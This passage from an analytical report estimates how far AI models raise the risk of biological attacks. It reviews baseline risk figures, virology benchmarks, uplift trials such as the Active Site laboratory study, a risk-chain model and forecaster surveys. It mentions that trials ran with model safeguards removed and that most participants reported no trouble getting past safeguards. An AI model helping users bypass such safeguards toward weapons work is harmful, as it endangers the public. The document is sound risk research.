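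Attackers also respond to what defenders say in public. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that the group took an interest in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) reviews the wider debate about using numbers in terrorism research and finds support for simple models that readers can inspect, alongside a written account of the threat. The DHS tree, with up to 192,928 scenarios for a single agent, was far from simple and hard to inspect.

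### How the estimate changes with the definition

Many of the published figures for biological risk describe different events, so they do not contradict each other. The figures vary most with the number of deaths used to define the event.

Past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons roughly follow a power law, in which events become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a factor of about three. The share of deadly attacks that kill at least $x$ people is then

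$$P(\text{deaths}\ge x)=x^{-0.5},$$

or one in 100 for 10,000 deaths and one in 316 for 100,000. They assume one attack a year, which gives yearly risks of 1% and 0.3%.

That assumption is probably too high, since most of the recorded incidents harmed nobody. Only one crime in 25 years and one terrorist incident in 42 years killed anyone, or about one deadly attack every 16 years. At that rate, the two risks fall to 0.06% and 0.02%. The deadliest attack in those records killed five people, so any estimate for 100,000 deaths assumes that the power law still holds at a death toll 20,000 times larger.

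| Event | Yearly estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group or individual kills anyone | 6% | Two deadly cases |
| Group or individual kills over 10,000 | 0.06% to 1% | Power law |
| Group or individual kills over 100,000 | 0.02% to 0.3% | Power law |
| State attack kills thousands to tens of thousands | 1% | Mostly one outbreak in China |
| Research on enhanced viruses causes a pandemic, by accident or misuse | 0.016% to 0.8% | Gryphon Scientific's study |

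Estimates of the chance of human extinction differ by a factor of more than 100. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or about one in 5,000 a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own calculations from terrorism, war and laboratory research range from about one in 700,000 a year to one in 60 million. The conference survey was informal, and its participants had chosen to attend a meeting about global catastrophes. The calculations use some made-up numbers, such as a one in 10,000 chance that a research pandemic ends in extinction, and they leave out future technology.

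The specialists' median of 0.3% a year is a sensible central estimate of the chance that people cause, by any means, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. Righetti's lower estimate of 0.15%, which covers only lone attackers, is consistent with it. Values from about 0.05% to 1% are defensible, and the upper part of that range is easier to defend for someone who thinks a laboratory or a vaccine trial caused the 1977 influenza epidemic.

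As with nuclear war, how much risk AI adds depends on how much of the baseline comes from the route it affects. If lone attackers account for half of a baseline of 0.3% a year, AI that doubled their chance of success would add 0.15 percentage points a year. If they account for only a tenth, with accidents and states making up the rest, the same AI would add 0.03 points.

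## Measuring how much AI helps people with biological work

Some attackers who would have failed alone might succeed with advice from an AI model. Researchers can test part of this safely by setting people a harmless task and comparing those who have AI with those who don't. The task may be a set of exam questions, a written plan that specialists grade, or a laboratory experiment. Laboratory trials are the best guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker has to do the work and not just describe it. However, researchers have run very few.

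### Benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. The non-profit SecureBio developed one of the most influential in biology, the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen leading experts, who each took part of the test, averaged 22%. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%.

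These scores compare AI with experts, so they measure a model's knowledge rather than how much it helps people. A specialist has also already put the questions into clear technical language and included the relevant facts.

Models do less well when they have to work out for themselves what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, the AI receives what the laboratory knew at a certain point and has to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so. The scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because the criteria follow the laboratory's decision, which may not have been the only sensible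 choice, and because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because older benchmarks rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

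### Novices answering benchmark questions

A benchmark can measure uplift if people answer the same questions with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Ten participants with no science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and Python programming experience but were still novices in biology, and they typically did one long computer task each. Participants without AI could still search the internet. Everyone had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

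AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio, 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), exaggerates the difference in scores.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
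| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The first two tests use questions with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would be right at most about 6% of the time, so the novices without AI may have done little better than chance on the virology test. The experts' scores may understate their ability, because they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

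AI gave no advantage on the long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, so no one had to search for the information. This suggests that much of AI's benefit on such tasks comes from finding the right source, so people who already have it gain less. This evidence is limited, because participants' instructions for that problem were missing a section by mistake and the models sometimes refused to help.

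The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. The clearest exception was a general test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI beat the best model by 28% to 21%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. In general, people failed to get the best out of the models even on a computer, where a lack of manual skill could not have been the reason.

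Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, which goes a little too far. Participants may have had difficulties they did not mention, and the questions came from academic tests and were not requests for help with an attack.

### Written plans

In planning trials, people write out how they would do something difficult, and specialists judge whether it would work. The first large trials found no clear effect. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had 36 experts, students and novices plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly lower than plans made without AI, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither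 difference was statistically significant. The chatbots were the public versions, and their refusals to answer may have hidden some of the models' abilities.

OpenAI ran a similar trial in 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points, but these gains weren't statistically significant either. Both trials tested models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how much current models help.

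In 2025, Anthropic reported a larger effect from a trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic concluded that Claude helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The institute looked at seven leading AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

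Later trials recruited people with doctorates in biology. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic ran one trial on a written virology protocol and another on a full catastrophic scenario. Reviewers of the protocols counted *critical failures*, errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview. Earlier averages were 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, while a group with only the internet averaged 11.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and reviewers judged no plan in the catastrophic scenario both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

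People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, a sign that these averages vary a lot by chance in small groups. But the drop from 11.6 to 4.3 is too large to dismiss, and it may matter more than the lack of working protocols suggests. If critical errors occur randomly and independently, with an average of $m$ per protocol, the chance of a protocol with none is $e^{-m}$.

| Average number of critical failures | Chance of a protocol with none |
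|---|---|
| 11.6 | 0.001% |
| 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 4.3 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |

These percentages are only an illustration, because real errors cluster in the work of less careful people. They show how successive models could each reduce errors while every protocol still fails, and then a slightly better model could lead to many protocols that work.

Anthropic uses two thresholds to describe these results. A model with *CB-1* capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with *CB-2* capabilities could in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

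It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026 and is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect only bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, each with 16 participants. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

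If the graders are right, the model made participants more than seven times as fast, since the 16-hour job would otherwise have taken about 120 hours. But the 120-hour figure is an opinion, and people who have just relied on a tool may overestimate how much they needed it. A second group working without the model would have been a better comparison. Finishing sooner may also be of little use to an attacker if the plan scores 3 out of 10 for feasibility, unless they spend the time saved fixing it.

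Graders can recognise known mistakes in a plan, but nobody carries the plan out, so they may miss an error that would make it fail or reject a plan that would have worked.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers blocked AI for the second group, including AI summaries in search engines.

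The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off, so refusals were less likely than in RAND's trial to lower the results. Before being randomly assigned to groups, all participants took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

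The trial had five tasks, and the main measure was whether people completed three of them: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three represent the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

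So few people succeeded that three more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 9.1% and put it ahead of the internet group. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the results also surprised most forecasters. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not transform what novices could do, but it does little to show that AI gave no help.

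The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But people's experiences during the trial may have affected who kept attending, so the comparison of everyone who started is more reliable. People with AI also grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked.

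Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a reduction of about a quarter, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, knowing that the main measure had produced few successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. A modest benefit is still the best reading of the evidence, since results at nearly all the intermediate stages also suggest one.

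An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also suggested some benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless substance. The difference between people with AI and people with only the internet was not statistically significant, but with ten participants only a very large difference would have been.

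The Active Site trial also helps estimate the baseline. Five people with little experience and no AI, but with a good laboratory and the internet, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Novices' baseline ability is therefore low but not zero, which people had disagreed about for years.

### Wrong advice and missing skill

The result could mean that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that no chatbot can teach, or that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents evidence for the second explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing which of the supplied pieces to use and how to join them. People can do this step entirely on a computer.

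Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to ask for materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right pieces, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

The handwork looks easier when only the 29 people who got the computer step right are counted, because 12 successes out of 29 is 41%, while 12 out of 56 is 21%. If all 60 people had received and followed correct advice, and had then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the computer step right were likely to be more capable at the bench too. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and a participant who got past that task could still fail the next one.

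Hong and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable for the computer step, where someone can check a new model's answer against the correct one, but it remains a guess for the hands-on work until people try that work with the newer models.

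The cell-growing task is evidence against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Specialists had expected beginners to find it hard, because it requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so videos may have replaced some mentoring.

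*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop attackers. The cell results support this argument for basic skills, but the very low success rate across the three core tasks shows that most beginners still failed at a longer project, with or without AI. Some attacks require something closer to one basic task and others something closer to the whole sequence, so neither result applies to all attacks.

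### Why benchmark gains shrink in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found that AI multiplied novices' scores by about 3.4. That is above 2.62, the upper end of the Active Site trial's interval for both the main measure and a typical task. The two trials used similar models from mid-2025, so the gap probably isn't just chance, although the participants and tasks differed.

One cause is that a novice has to ask the right question and recognise a bad answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is wrong. Joe Torres of Active Site said the models quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Experts write benchmark questions, and they can filter out such answers.

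The medical study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) isolates this cause well because it involved no physical skill. AI models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a comparison group, so most of the models' ability was lost in their conversations with users.

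Small error rates also compound over long projects. A model that gives correct advice on 90% of decisions will score 90% on a benchmark that tests them one at a time. But someone who follows its advice through ten such decisions in a row, with no chance to notice and correct a mistake, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Participants in the Active Site trial could try again after a failed experiment, which helps if the failure shows where the mistake was, but beginners often could not tell.

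Some people may have used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, nor were those who uploaded more images. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

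These causes would have less effect on a trained biologist, who can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. OpenAI reports an experiment in which a model proposed changes to a standard laboratory procedure, scientists tested them, and the procedure improved. No human told the model which ideas to pursue. The experiment shows that a model's advice can work in the lab when skilled people carry it out, but it didn't measure uplift, because no second group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without AI.

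### What nobody has measured

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and six months passed before the results appeared. In the METR essay, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict anything useful. Between trials, companies could keep using benchmarks for each new model. Active Site planned to publish a second trial later in 2026.

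Trials also have to be bigger. If AI doubled the internet group's 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti says money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a trial. An easier measure, such as how far each person gets, needs fewer participants but is less closely linked to producing a finished virus.

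Paid volunteers differ from attackers in ways that bias the results in both directions. A determined attacker might work for years, learn to use AI well and recruit help. But the trial gave volunteers a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to hide their work from the police. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Righetti does not know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and no one has the data to find out. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as a worst case.

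For good reasons, no public trial has used a dangerous germ. Building parts of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably break the treaty that bans such weapons. No trial has tested large-scale production either, a stage that several state programmes struggled with. Evidence about these steps must therefore come from history and from harmless substitutes, which may behave differently from dangerous germs.

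The most serious gap is the lack of laboratory trials with trained biologists. Laboratory trials have so far used beginners, while trials with experts have used written plans. In Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain, more skilled people are more likely to be behind an attack that has many steps, so helping them a little could add more risk than helping beginners a lot. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with experts now, though he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the results could be dangerous to publish.

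## Turning test results into an estimate of added risk

A laboratory trial can show how many more people complete a task when they have AI. To turn that into a change in the yearly probability of an epidemic, an analyst must also estimate how many people would misuse the skill, how many of them would fail for other reasons, and how often a release would spread. In 2025 Righetti built a risk chain that does this for lone attackers, defined as one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

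### The six inputs

Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups by training. For each group $j$, he multiplies the number of people who could afford the equipment ($A$), the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory ($L$), the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside it ($O$), and the share who would try in a given year ($R$). The sum over the groups is the expected number of attacks. He multiplies it by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic ($E$), and then by the deaths an epidemic would cause ($D$):

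$$P(\text{epidemic in a year})\approx E\sum_j A_jL_jO_jR_j,\qquad \text{expected deaths}=P\times D .$$

In the table, a science graduate is someone with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Input without AI | PhD biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $L$: could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
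| $O$: would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| $R$: would try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

The estimates of the number of people have the best evidence. American universities award about 2,600 relevant biology doctorates a year. Righetti multiplied that by 16 to include earlier graduates whose skills are still useful, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing his result with private sources.

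Skill is harder to estimate. When he wrote, Righetti knew of no public study of how well non-experts do at laboratory work, so he used earlier expert judgements, a survey, and error rates in other technical jobs such as surgery. Success also depends on persistence. He assumed that of the people who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. In the survey answers he used, 63% of science graduates' successes came from people who kept going for at least a year. AI would therefore make the most difference if it let novices succeed within three to six months, since few would continue for a year.

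The tables that summarise Righetti's model mislabel $O$ as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The section of his report that estimates $O$ defines it as the share who succeed against real-world obstacles, given that they can already do the laboratory work. If the label were right, trained biologists would fail much more often than novices. The report is also inconsistent about the value of $O$ for the two less trained groups. The executive summary gives 33%, the results tables give 26%, and one passage mentions 50%. A reader who took the label literally would get nearly the same baseline, by coincidence, but would more than double the estimated risk in the AI scenario.

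To estimate $E$, Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick the right one, and an 80% chance that it would spread. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. He estimated $D$ at 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on the history of natural epidemics.

### The arithmetic with and without AI

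For PhD biologists without AI, the expected number of attacks in a year is

$$150{,}000\times0.20\times0.67\times\frac{0.3}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.0060 .$$

The same multiplication gives 0.0016 attacks a year for science graduates and 0.0005 for the others. The total is 0.0081 attacks a year, or about one every 120 years. A fifth of these attacks would start an epidemic.

The AI scenario is hypothetical. It assumes that a trial found that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus within three months, and that a panel of judges rated attack plans written with AI as satisfactory. Righetti therefore raised the share of graduates with the necessary skill from 1% to 11%. He also raised the share from 20% to 40% for PhD biologists and from 0.1% to 1% for the others. He doubled the share of the two less trained groups who would try, because people who expect to succeed are more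 likely to start.

He left $O$ unchanged, although the scenario includes help with planning. The few novices who can make a virus without AI are unusually able and would probably cope well with other obstacles too. With AI, more ordinary people would get that far, and he assumed that their lower ability would roughly cancel out the help with planning.

| | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
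| Attacks a year by PhD biologists | 0.0060 | 0.0121 |
| Attacks a year by science graduates | 0.0016 | 0.0343 |
| Attacks a year by others | 0.0005 | 0.0104 |
| All attacks | 0.0081 | 0.0568 |
| Chance of an epidemic (a fifth of the above) | 0.16% | 1.14% |
| Published median | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Published 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

AI also changes who the attacker is likely to be. PhD biologists account for 74% of attacks without AI but 21% in the AI scenario, where most attacks come from science graduates.

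The published medians differ slightly from the products in the table because Righetti ran a simulation instead of just multiplying his best guesses. He gave each input a range, had a computer draw 100,000 random sets of values, and reported the median result. Most of the inputs have *lognormal* distributions, which have a long tail of high values. With such inputs, the median result generally differs from the product of typical values.

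The gap is much larger for deaths. Multiplying the probabilities in the table by 2.5 million gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. The published medians are 2,000 without AI (90% range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). A lognormal distribution from 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million figure is close to that mean, so using it pushes the product above the simulated median.

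This matters because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of the 12,000 that Righetti reports. Most of that difference comes from unlikely combinations of many willing attackers and a very severe epidemic, the cases with the least evidence.

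The two ranges for the chance of an epidemic overlap so much that the top of the baseline range, 1.4%, is above the central estimate with AI. But both calculations depend on the same unknowns, so the sevenfold ratio between the two probabilities is less uncertain than either probability.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, an increase of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with Righetti's 0.9. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the specialists alone, the estimates rose from 0.2% to 0.6% and from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths. All the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. Even so, some of their 90% ranges for the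 same input did not overlap.

### Intent matters as much as skill

Skill and intent enter the formula in the same way, so doubling either for a group doubles the expected attacks by that group. The two differ in how uncertain they are. The next table varies one input at a time across Righetti's 90% range and keeps the others at their baseline values.

| Input | Range | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
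|---|---|---|
| Skill of PhD biologists | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% |
| Intent of PhD biologists | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.25% |
| Skill of science graduates | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% |
| Intent of science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.44% |

Uncertainty about how many trained biologists want to start an epidemic changes the estimate 23-fold, while uncertainty about their skill changes it about fivefold. Laboratory trials cannot reduce the uncertainty about how many want to.

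Much of the increase in the AI scenario also comes from assumptions about intent. Without the assumption that AI doubles the willingness of the less trained groups, the chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.69% instead of 1.14%. Nearly half of the added risk depends on a guess about how people would react to AI. One reviewer considered raising the intent figures but decided this was too speculative, and two others made similar points. The 0.69% estimate is close to the reviewers' median of 0.6%.

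Skill and intent can interact strongly. In Righetti's simulations, expected annual deaths stay below 10,000 if only science graduates' skill rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected annual deaths exceed 100,000.

The evidence on intent consists mostly of a few old cases and comparisons with other kinds of violence, such as mass shootings and attempts to kill American presidents. This record can do little to confirm the baseline rates. Applied to everyone in the three groups, including those who could not succeed, the rates imply that about 2.6 people a year spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon, or about 80 in 30 years. For intent, Righetti cites a public database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024.

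That gap doesn't refute his figures, because they apply only to people who could succeed, and those who expect to fail may never start. Police may also keep foiled plots secret. For one toxin, public reports suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more, but even they would struggle to predict shifts in terrorism. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, so a rate from one decade can be badly wrong for the next.

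### Putting a real trial result into the model

No published trial has found the ten-point gain that the AI scenario assumes. In the Active Site trial, slightly fewer novices completed the three core tasks with AI than without it.

Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task in that trial 1.42 times as likely. With Righetti's inputs, if AI multiplied the skill of the two less trained groups by 1.42 and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. Using 2.62, the upper end of the estimate's interval, would give 0.23%.

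The trial did not include trained biologists, who account for most of the baseline. If AI also made them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance would again be 0.23%. A modest gain for everyone would thus add as much risk as the largest plausible gain for novices alone. These figures are for older AI models and assume that a gain on one task carries over to a whole project, but they are closer to a measurement than the AI scenario is.

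### What forecasters said before and after the trial

Another way to estimate the added risk is to ask people directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their estimates include accidents and attacks by states, which the lone-attacker model leaves out, but the death threshold is ten times higher than the model's.

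The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 things that AI might become able to do, and the median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark of questions about failed experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests with SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% estimate had therefore been met before the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, was published.

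The 1.5% forecast is not a reliable estimate of the current risk, because the participants believed such a model was years away and may have imagined it arriving with other abilities that o3 lacked. Their answers to another question also suggest that they read a lot into the test. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which is surely more alarming than a high score on a written test. The difference between 1.25% and 1.5% may be noise, but a coherent forecaster would put the risk much higher in the live-virus scenario.

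In the scenario where half of non-experts could make a virus, the experts estimated that the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This forecast assumes the measures work as intended, and nobody has yet observed an effect of that size.

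*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial. The forecasters had a chance to learn something new and change their minds.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
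|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, although 17 virologists are too few to be sure. AI did well on a virology test sooner than forecasters in one survey expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than forecasters in the other expected.

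The same 77 people also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. They answered after o3 had passed the virology test, so the jump to 1.5% that the earlier group had predicted did not happen. The groups were different, but the result is a reason to distrust people's predictions of how a future event would change their beliefs.

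Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The results on novices' skill were a large surprise, but they changed the estimated risk only slightly.

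Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised the median risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. The formula for an effect on one route to catastrophe, $r=1+s(b-1)$, explains why. AI multiplies the risk along the novices' route by $b=5$, and the total by $r=0.7/0.3\approx2.3$, so

$$s=\frac{2.3-1}{5-1}\approx0.33 .$$

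The forecasters answered as if attacks by novices made up about a third of the baseline. Their median estimate for a 50% success rate (a tenfold uplift) was 1.3%, which implies nearly the same share. In the lone-attacker model, the two less trained groups account for 26% of the baseline, and multiplying their skill by five would double the total. The agreement is partly coincidence, since the forecasters' figure also covers accidents and states. But in both cases most of the baseline comes from people who would not benefit from help for novices, so an uplift in a task produces a much smaller uplift in risk.

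After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. Those figures may well be too low, given how far off the forecasters were about the virology test.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely and found it weak. They examined four studies in which people planned an attack with the help of a language model. The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024 found no clear effect. A third study had about a dozen students and did not compare the model with the internet. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to judge it. The reviewers' main objection was that getting information is an early step of many, and they knew of no empirical study that connected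 better access to information with success at the later steps. They called for research on the whole process.

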